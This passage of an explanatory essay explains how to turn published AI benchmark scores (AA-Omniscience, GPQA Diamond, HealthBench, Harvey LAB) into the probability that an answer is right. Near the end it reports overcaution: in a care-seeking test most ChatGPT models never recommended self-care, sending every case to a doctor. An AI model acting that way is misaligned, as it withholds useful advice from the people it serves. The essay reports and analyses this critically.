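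Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most common, a mathematics contest called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader who finds a score for one model will therefore often find none for its rivals or for the next version of the same model.

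Their count of subjects matters more to someone who uses only one model. Nearly three quarters of the announcements mentioned at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Science supplies 30.4% of the questions in these tests, health and medicine 11.5%, and law 7.3%. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, law makes up 9% of the questions, so a model could get every law question wrong and still score 91%. No real model is likely to be that uneven, but you couldn't rule it out from the overall score, so a tenant with a legal question needs the law score by itself.

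Developers increasingly write the tests as well as choosing them. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks in the study, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For the benchmarks new in 2025 that Western developers chose, the industry share was 64.5%, and OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks of its own. A developer's test can still be good, and HealthBench is more relevant to a patient than most academic tests. But outsiders can't repeat an internal test such as MedChemBench.

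The study covers announcements but not system cards, so it would miss a health score that appeared only in a card. It also covers a single year, and one researcher sorted the benchmarks into categories before the others reviewed the result. These limits affect the counts less than the broader claim that developers use benchmarks mainly to tell a story of progress, because that claim depends on how the authors interpreted the announcements.

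Developers often drop a test because it has become too easy, but they may also drop it to save money or to avoid an unfavourable comparison. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on MMLU, on which several leading models had already passed 90%. Sometimes an unfavourable result appears in the table but not in the text. Vellum found one in OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects, against 65.0% for Fable 5.1. Reading the whole table, including the footnotes, can reveal such results.

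### Whether self-reported scores are inflated

Developers may also overstate the scores they do publish. To check this, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself on one model from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025, and compared its results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
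| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error shows how far Epoch AI's score might be off by chance. Epoch AI divided each model's gap by the standard error and found that no gap was too large to be due to chance. The largest was one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

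The individual tests are weak, however. A gap usually counts as significant only if it reaches about two standard errors, so a developer could have overstated its score by three points without the test detecting it. Pooling the models gives a more precise estimate. I leave out Mistral, which had not published a score, because Epoch AI used a third-party score that Mistral endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's result. The average gap across the seven is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. Developers may overstate their scores slightly, but an average overstatement of five points or more would be very hard to reconcile with these figures.

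A one-point difference hardly matters to a reader, but it is less clear how far the finding extends beyond GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI tested the best model from each developer for which it had its own result. GPQA Diamond is a public multiple-choice test that outsiders often repeat, so a developer has little to gain from a false score that others can check in an afternoon. Epoch AI warns that the result may not hold for other benchmarks. The finding gives a reader good reason to accept a published GPQA score, some reason to accept scores on other public tests, and very little information about tests that only the developer can run.

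Repeating a test also can't reveal a fault in the test itself. If the answer key is wrong or the model has seen the questions before, Epoch AI's run will have the same problem as the developer's.

### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known case of a faulty answer key. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly conflicted with the official answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points, as Baack and colleagues report. If all those official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 71% on this set. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in 2025 release announcements came after the review.

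The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the test, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68% on this set in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). That score is not comparable with scores on the original exam, because both the questions and the answer key have changed.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, looked for faults on a much larger scale. They had a program built on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The program checked for unclear instructions, missing software or files, and bad grading, including wrong answers in the answer key. A fault counted as major if it made the task unsolvable.

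| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks inspected | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

The fields where laypeople most need a score have the highest rates of faults. Those rates are probably too high, because the program reports some faults incorrectly. When the researchers reviewed 56 of the major faults by hand, they fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% if partly correct findings count. If the 73% held for the medical tests, the medical figure would fall to about 30%. This correction is rough because the 56 faults came from 12 prominent benchmarks, not from the medical tests as a group. The program also misses some faults. Of 21 that the maintainers of one coding benchmark had fixed on their own, it found 14 in full and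 three in part.

Faults of this kind mostly make a model look worse than it is, because they turn good answers into failures. When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on one coding benchmark and 9.6% on another. If a share *e* of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model that gives the true answer always loses the point on those questions, then

measured score ≈ true accuracy × (1 − *e*)

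If a tenth of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that scores 63% would have a true accuracy of about 70%. Readers will rarely know how much of the key is wrong, and some faults raise scores instead, by accepting wrong answers. But a low score on a medical test may reflect faults in the test as much as in the model, and a reader who takes it at face value may rely on the model too little.

### Test questions in the training data

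A model's training text may include a benchmark's questions and answers, and the model can then repeat answers it could not have worked out. This is called contamination, and it makes the score overstate how well the model will do on new questions. A model that gets 70% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%.

Baack and colleagues also describe a milder problem, in which a developer tunes the model to a test's style without training it on the questions. This also raises the score, but the improvement may disappear when a user words a request differently from the test.

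Outsiders find contamination hard to measure because developers seldom publish their training data. Solution leakage, a related fault, is easier to count. It occurs when the task itself contains the solution, so the model can find it there without having memorised anything. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Aleithan and colleagues that put the rate of solution leakage in the coding benchmark SWE-bench at 32.7%.

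Something similar may be happening on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 of its questions are invalid, but the best model misses only about seven questions in all. If the estimate is right, the model must have given the official answer to at least nine of the invalid questions. The estimate may be too high, the questions may be badly written but still have an answer that a good chemist would choose, or the model may have learned the answer key. The score alone can't show which explanation is right.

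A model cannot have memorised questions written after its training ended, so some benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench in programming, keep adding new problems. If a test is older than the model and its answers are public, the score is best read as an upper estimate.

### Ceilings

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen within one generation of models. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, up from its predecessor's 83.0%. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, the score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes both tests as saturated.

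Errors in the answer key can put the ceiling below 100%. Gema and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, rechecked MMLU's questions and found errors in 6.49% of them. A model that always gave the true answer might score only about 93.5%, so models that pass 90% have little room left. Any difference between two of them may reflect which one agrees more often with the mistakes in the key.

Saturation is a bigger problem when choosing between models than when deciding whether to rely on an answer. A score of 97% on a sound test should reassure a reader whose questions are like those in the test. It is a much weaker guide to harder questions, where two models that both score 97% could differ widely.

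Developers also tend to stop reporting saturated tests, and evaluators tend to stop running them, as Vals AI did with GPQA Diamond. The newest models may therefore have no score on the test that best matches a reader's question. The score of an older model from the same developer is a reasonable substitute if the reader remembers that it belongs to a different model. Newer models usually do better, but Fable 5.1 scored lower than Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional.

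### Tests that don't measure what they name

A test can have an error-free answer key, new questions and plenty of room for higher scores, and still measure the wrong thing. Developers disagree about what some tests measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning".

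Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of intelligence and personality, because nobody can observe those traits directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and psychologists assess it by checking how results on different tests correlate. Two tests of the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than either does with a test of something else (discriminant validity).

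Suppose ten models take two tests of legal knowledge and one of arithmetic. If the two legal tests rank the models very differently, at least one of them may not be measuring legal knowledge, or the two may be based on different definitions of it. If all three tests rank the models in the same order, the legal tests might be measuring arithmetic, or some general ability that helps on all three.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks run on 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias, and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. After they dropped eight benchmarks for saturation or formatting trouble, the tests of ability mostly produced similar rankings. But the rankings were often as similar between tests of different abilities as between tests of the same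 one, so labelling a test "reasoning" rather than "knowledge" gave little indication of how it would rank the models.

They checked this on individual questions with a standard formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. They measured the improvement with the AUC, the same measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for readers' confidence. The AUC rose by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests and by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, so using separate abilities helped no more for the mixed pairs than for two tests of reasoning.

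The method does find differences where they exist. Some tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. When a test of one kind was paired with a test of the other, using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062.

Desai and colleagues used format and concept label to predict how closely two benchmarks agreed, and sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a label (0.275 against 0.138). The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key exactly, and free answers graded by another model. People who ask a model for advice don't usually give it four options, so a test with free answers matches their use better, even if a multiple-choice test has a label closer to their field.

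Individual tests can also measure something other than what their label suggests. BBQ is a test of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result in commercial releases. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

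The researchers did not remove the effect of general ability. A model that is better in general will do better on almost any test, which could make different abilities look alike. They also compared how the models ranked, not how often each was right. And they grouped tests by concept rather than by field, so their results don't show whether a test labelled "law" or "health" measures knowledge of that field.

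Readers can check a field label more simply by rereading the sample questions and asking what someone would need to know to answer them. A tax question that states the income, the rate and the allowance needs only arithmetic. A high score on such questions is weak evidence that the model knows which allowance applies, which is what a taxpayer is more likely to ask.

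## Turning a score into the probability that an answer is right

Even a sound test in the right field may not give a reader the probability that an answer is right, because most published scores measure something else. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, which together imply a hallucination rate of 69%. When the model gave an answer, it was right about 76% of the time, which is different from all three figures.

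The numbers differ because each one divides a different count by a different total.

| Figure | How to calculate it | What it offers a reader with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | The probability that the answer is right, but only if the model answered every question |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong answers) ÷ all questions | Nothing by itself, but the probability when combined with accuracy |
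| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not get right | Nothing by itself, but the probability when combined with accuracy |
| Reliability when answering | Right answers ÷ (right + wrong answers) | The probability itself |
| Rubric score | Points earned ÷ points available | A measure of quality, not a probability |
| Win rate | Comparisons won ÷ comparisons made | A ranking of models |
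| All-pass rate | Tasks that meet every criterion ÷ all tasks | The probability that a whole piece of work meets the standard |

When a model has no reason to abstain, you can use its accuracy as the share of its answers that are right. GPQA Diamond doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 96.3% is in practice also the share of its answers that were right. On a test that allows for "I don't know", the two figures can be very different.

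### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The model answers without a search engine or any documents, so the test measures what it can recall.

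A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and rewrote or discarded any that were ambiguous. The researchers tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court. A tenant's question about a deposit is very different, so the tenant will have to adjust any probability taken from the test.

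The instructions tell the model to give only the answer, and to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A reader who omits a similar instruction may get more guesses than the test suggests.

A second language model then compares each answer with the official one and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the official answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted.

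Readers may sometimes disagree with these grades. For a question about which version of NumPy, a programming library, introduced a certain feature, the grader's instructions count "1.5" as incorrect because the official answer is "1.5.0". For a question about who devised the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, a model gets "not attempted" if it answers that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, even though Ginet is the right answer.

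Artificial Analysis replaced this version in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics as before. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model to GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

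### From published figures to reliability when answering

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number that are partly correct and *a* the number of questions the model did not attempt. The total is *N* = *c* + *i* + *p* + *a*. Artificial Analysis publishes three figures:

accuracy = *c* ÷ *N*

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ *N*

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*i* + *p* + *a*)

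A reader with a definite answer needs a fourth figure, *c* ÷ (*c* + *i*), which is the reliability when answering. It follows from the first two. Accuracy counts the right answers per hundred questions, and the net score is the same count minus the wrong answers, so the difference between them is the number of wrong answers per hundred:

wrong = accuracy − net score

reliability when answering = accuracy ÷ (accuracy + wrong)

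Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 − 46 = 22 of every hundred questions wrong. It gave 68 + 22 = 90 definite answers per hundred questions, and 68 of those, or 76%, were right.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. It is not among the three most accurate models that Artificial Analysis names, but its hallucination rate is 11%, and a reader can work out its accuracy from that. The wrong answers are the hallucination rate times the share of questions the model did not get right, so, with all figures as fractions of 1:

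net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) ÷ (1 + hallucination rate)

This gives (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11, or about 59%. Carbon therefore answered about 5 in every hundred questions wrong, and 93% of its definite answers were right.

Carbon, the less accurate model, is therefore safer for a reader who cannot check the answers. Fable gets about nine more questions right per hundred than Carbon, but it also gets about 17 more wrong. Carbon does leave more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, compared with a tenth for Fable, but this matters little to someone who can look up the missing answers or do without them.

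The 17-point gap in reliability is too large to come from rounding or chance. Artificial Analysis rounds its figures to whole numbers, which could shift each result by about a point, and the random choice of test questions could shift it by one or two more.

Jackson and colleagues chose not to use reliability when answering as their main measure, although earlier benchmarks had. A model could score 100% on it by answering one easy question and declining the rest, which is a good reason not to rank models by it alone. But the net score has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would get zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Someone choosing a model should look at both its accuracy, to see how often it will give a right answer, and its reliability when answering, but only reliability matters for judging an answer the model has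 already given.

The formula also leaves out partly correct answers, which a reader will still receive. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the older version of the test, Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. So 23.8% of all questions were answered wrongly and 2.4% partly correctly. Reliability when answering was 73.8%. It would have been 71.9% if partly correct answers counted as wrong, and 74.5% if they counted as right. A reader can ignore a difference of this size unless the answer has to be exact, as with the dose of a drug.

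### What a hallucination rate does and doesn't show

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right, though it is easily mistaken for the share of answers that are false. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 69%, so the rate can't be a share of all the questions.

In 2025, the models with the highest and lowest rates could be about equally reliable. The table shows results from the original study and from the two versions of the test in 2026. The formulas above give the last column and any figure that Artificial Analysis did not publish.

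| Model and test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 48% | 5 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026, older version | 65% | 64% | 43 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026, older version | 67% | 73% | 43 | 74% |
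| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026, version 1.1 | 68% | 69% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026, version 1.1 | 59% | 11% | 54 | 93% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.5 Haiku first for its low hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. But per hundred questions, Haiku gave only 16 right answers and 22 wrong ones, while GPT-5 gave 39 right and 49 wrong. More than half of each model's definite answers were wrong, so someone who switched from GPT-5 to Haiku because of its low hallucination rate would have got fewer answers that were no more likely to be right.

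The same caution applies to Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. If its accuracy were 40%, 94% of the answers it gave would be right, but if its accuracy were only 10%, 74% would be. A low hallucination rate is a good sign, but a reader also needs the accuracy to work out the probability that an answer is right.

Changes in the hallucination rate can be just as misleading. The rate rose by nine points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but reliability when answering fell by only one point. The newer model also answered slightly more questions correctly, and the net score stayed the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar case, in which Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%.

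Companies also use "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first listed 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance.

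Both companies could be right, because a rate depends on how hard the questions are, whether the model can search, and which total the evaluator divides by. A reader who sees only "hallucination rate: 2%" can't tell whether this means 2% of answers, 2% of statements within answers, or 2% of the questions the model failed to get right. The reader can't convert the figure into a probability without knowing the denominator.

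### Results for a single field

The figures so far cover all six fields together, but a patient or a tenant wants one for health or law. Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of net scores by field, with the scores normalised (rescaled separately within each field), so the highest score in a field is green and the lowest is red, whatever the scores are.

Suppose the net scores in law run from −40 to 10, and those in health from 20 to 70. The best model in each field would be the same green, although the one in law gives nearly as many wrong answers as right ones and the one in health gives far more right than wrong. The chart therefore helps the tenant choose a model for law, but not decide how far to rely on it. For that, the tenant would need both the model's actual net score and its accuracy in law.

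The choice of model can still matter. In the original study, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A reader who has chosen a model from the chart can start from its overall reliability when it answers, but that figure is a rough estimate for any one field.

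Scores for narrower subjects have another problem, which is that they depend on few questions. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

The current version has about 71 questions per topic if its 3,000 questions are divided equally. If a model gets 70% of them right, the margin of error is about 10.6 points either way, so its true rate on questions of that kind could easily be anywhere from 59% to 81%. The original version had about 143 questions per topic, which gave a margin of 7.5 points. For each of the six fields, with about 500 questions, the margin is 4 points, and for the whole test it is less than 2.

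Reliability when answering is calculated from even fewer questions, because it excludes abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a definite answer to about 63% of the questions, which would be about 45 on an average topic. With 42 topics, a model's score should also fall outside the margin on about two of them by chance, so the topic where it scores highest may only reflect luck.

Running the test again doesn't remove this error. When Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times, the overall scores barely changed, and they took this as a reason to run the test only once. But each run used the same questions, so the repeats show how consistent a model is on those questions, not how well it would do on different ones about the same subject.

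Small samples are a particular problem for people who run the test themselves on the published questions. The original public set had 600 questions, or about 14 per topic, so a topic score of 70% has a margin of error of 24 points. Jackson and colleagues warn that results for single fields or topics on this set are not reliable.

### Rubric points and win rates

HealthBench scores are based on points rather than the number of right answers. An average of 63% might mean that every reply was sound but left out about a third of what the physicians wanted, or that about two thirds of the replies were perfect and the rest were useless. A patient would want to rely on the model much more in the first case, but no formula can determine which case it is from the average alone.

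Like GDPval's comparison with human experts, a win rate against another model is not a probability of being right. Some evaluators show a judge two pieces of work on the same task, ask which is better, and turn the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

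Fable 5.1 scored 130 points above Fable 5 on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis' version of OpenAI's GDPval. That gap corresponds to winning about 68% of head-to-head comparisons with Fable 5, and it could be the same whether both models' work is good or bad.

Having experts as judges does not change this. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025) describes a system in which lawyers compare two outputs for the same task, choose the one they prefer and explain why. Their choices are better informed than a tenant's would be, but they still only rank the outputs, and a lawyer who prefers one draft may not be willing to sign either.

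### All-or-nothing grading

At the other extreme, some tests give no credit unless everything is right. One is the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* that each task imitates the way large law firms assign and review work. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes a task about a fictional $458 million acquisition. The model has to read eight contracts and several other documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would affect, and write a memorandum for the deal team and the board. The task has 57 criteria, and a memorandum that misses any of them fails.

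Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, on 120 private tasks with a median of 55 criteria each. Three language models grade each piece of work, and the task's score is the share of them that mark every criterion as met. A stricter rule also sets the score to zero if the work contains any material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

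To find these errors, one model lists statements that seem false, and a second rechecks each one and drops any it finds were wrongly flagged. The models look for statements that contradict the documents, quote things that are not in them, or make claims about the case with no basis in the record. They do not check whether the work describes statutes and court decisions correctly, which a tenant would probably care about most.

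The leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* shows how much the score for the same work can depend on the measure. These results are for each model's highest effort setting.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
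| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model near the top of the leaderboard, but it averaged more than one material hallucination per task and passed fewer than half as many tasks as Astra for Law 6.2. A client who compared the models only on criteria met would choose the one whose work was most likely to mislead them.

The figures also clarify OpenAI's launch results. GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as many tasks as Claude Fable 5.2, but the pass rates are only 15% and 7%, so a law firm would have to correct most of the work from either model.

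A pass rate of 20.8% is the chance that a long document has no failures at all by a demanding standard. The chance that any one statement in it is right is much higher. A reader who needs a finished contract can use the pass rate almost directly. For a reader who needs a single fact from a document, the number of material hallucinations is more informative, although it doesn't include mistakes about the law itself.

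The results for individual areas of legal practice are very imprecise because each area has only five tasks, so a single task that satisfies all three judges adds 20 points to the area's score.

Another all-or-nothing rule counts a question only if the model gets it right on every attempt. Artificial Analysis uses this rule on AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test in which a model attempts each of 80 questions five times. It reasons that an analyst's answers are useful only if nobody has to check them again. A model with an 80% chance of being right on every attempt at every question would score only 33%, while a model that always got the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong would score 80%. Someone who asks once has an 80% chance of getting a right answer from either model, so the score that applies to them is the average over single attempts, which evaluators call pass@1.

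### Several claims in one answer

AA-Omniscience grades one fact at a time, but an ordinary reply may contain dozens. If a reply makes *n* claims, each with probability *r* of being right, and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right is *rⁿ*. For twenty claims at 95% each, this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For a 90% chance that all twenty are right, each would need a 99.5% chance of being right.

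This makes differences between models matter more in long answers. Suppose a reply contains five facts as hard as the questions in AA-Omniscience. All five would be right about 69% of the time at Gemini 4 Carbon's 93% per fact, and 25% of the time at Claude Fable 5.1's 76%.

Errors in real answers tend to cluster, however, rather than occur independently. A model that misreads a lease will probably make several mistakes about it, while one that reads it correctly may make none. The legal results show this pattern. If Astra for Law 6.2 had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria, it would pass only about 4% of the tasks, but it passed 20.8%. When errors cluster, more answers are completely right than the formula predicts, but the faulty ones contain more mistakes. The average number of errors doesn't change. For twenty claims, each 95% likely to be right, it is one per answer.

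A reader may need only some of the claims in a reply to be right. The patient with the sore back may get twenty statements about painkillers, kidneys and lithium, but the decision might depend on only three: that ibuprofen raises the level of lithium, that aspirin has little effect on it, and that aspirin is safe with the patient's other medicines. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 86%, compared with 36% for all twenty.

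## Adjusting the score to your own questions

A probability calculated from a published score applies to the questions on the test, as worded there. The tenant asks about other things, many of them easier, and uses an app that may search the web. The tenant may also leave out the one fact that settles the matter. Some of these differences make an answer more reliable than the score suggests, and others less. A reader can usually tell which way to adjust for each difference, and can sometimes estimate by how much.

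### Weighting the kinds of question you ask

A question mix is the share of each kind of question in a test or in one person's use. Suppose a legal test has equal numbers of questions about definitions, national statutes and local rules, and a model gets 2% of the definition questions wrong, 5% of the statute questions and 30% of the local-rule questions. A tenant who mostly asks about local rules will get a much higher error rate than a student who mostly asks about definitions.

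| Kind of question | Error rate | Share of the test | Share of the tenant's questions | Share of the student's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 2% | 33.3% | 10% | 70% |
| National statutes | 5% | 33.3% | 20% | 20% |
| Local rules | 30% | 33.3% | 70% | 10% |
| Average error | | 12.3% | 22.2% | 5.4% |

To get each average, multiply each error rate by the share of questions of that kind, and add up the results:

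error in use = Σ (share of your questions × error rate)

The economist Joshua Gans has built a theory of AI adoption on this arithmetic. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that an organisation's losses from a system's errors exceed the benchmark loss exactly when the tasks it uses most are those the system handles worst. Subtracting one average from the other shows why:

error in use − error on the test = Σ (your share − the test's share) × error rate

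Local rules add 11 points to the tenant's error rate, because they make up a far larger share of the tenant's questions than of the test's and the model is bad at them. The tenant has a smaller share of questions about definitions and statutes, but this lowers the rate by only about one point. *The benchmark trap*, a post on LessWrong, makes much the same argument and also proposes weighting each error by how much it harms the user.

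A reader deciding whether to trust a single answer should use the error rate for that kind of question, if the publisher gives it. An answer about a local rule has a 30% chance of being wrong, regardless of what else the tenant has asked this year. The weighted average is useful for choosing a model or deciding whether to use one regularly.

When a model declines some questions, the correct method is to weight its counts of right and wrong answers by your mix of questions, then divide the right answers by the total of both. Averaging its reliability across fields can give a different result. Suppose that, per hundred questions of each kind, a model gets 80 right and 5 wrong on statutes, and 20 right and 20 wrong on local rules, and declines the rest. When it answers, it is right 94% of the time on statutes and 50% on local rules, which average 72%. But someone who asks equally about both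 will get 100 right answers for every 25 wrong ones, so 80% of the model's answers will be right.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of care for 89.11% of 50 written cases. Half of the cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. The models generally recognised emergencies, and more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be watched at home. If they got 98% of the emergencies right, they must have got about 80% of the other cases right. Someone whose complaints are emergencies one time in ten could then expect the models to be right 82% of the time, seven points below the published score.

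The mix matters even more for minor complaints. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* describes a test in which 16 ChatGPT models each assessed 45 cases ten times, choosing between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, 13 of the cases needed only self-care, and just a few models, such as o3 and GPT-5, ever recommended it.

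A model that never recommends self-care could still score 71% on this test by getting all the other cases right. For a person whose complaints clear up by themselves four times in five, the same model would be right 20% of the time. Its mistakes would all be on the cautious side, which is better than missing an emergency. But if a model sends everyone to a doctor, the patient can't learn from its advice how serious the complaint is.

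### The inspection paradox

An earlier version of Gans's work, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), gives a reason to expect that averages will make models look better than users find them. It starts from the observation that a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Users care about how reliable a model is on their own task, but they usually see only an average over many tasks.

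Gans compares what a model knows to the pylons under a bridge. The model answers well close to a pylon. Between pylons it works from the nearest things it knows, and the planks sag more on a longer span. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If spans are safe only up to 6 metres, an engineer who relies on the 5-metre average will wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe.

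This is the inspection paradox: someone who lands at a random point is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more room. The general formula uses the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average length:

average gap a user meets = average gap × (1 + CV²)

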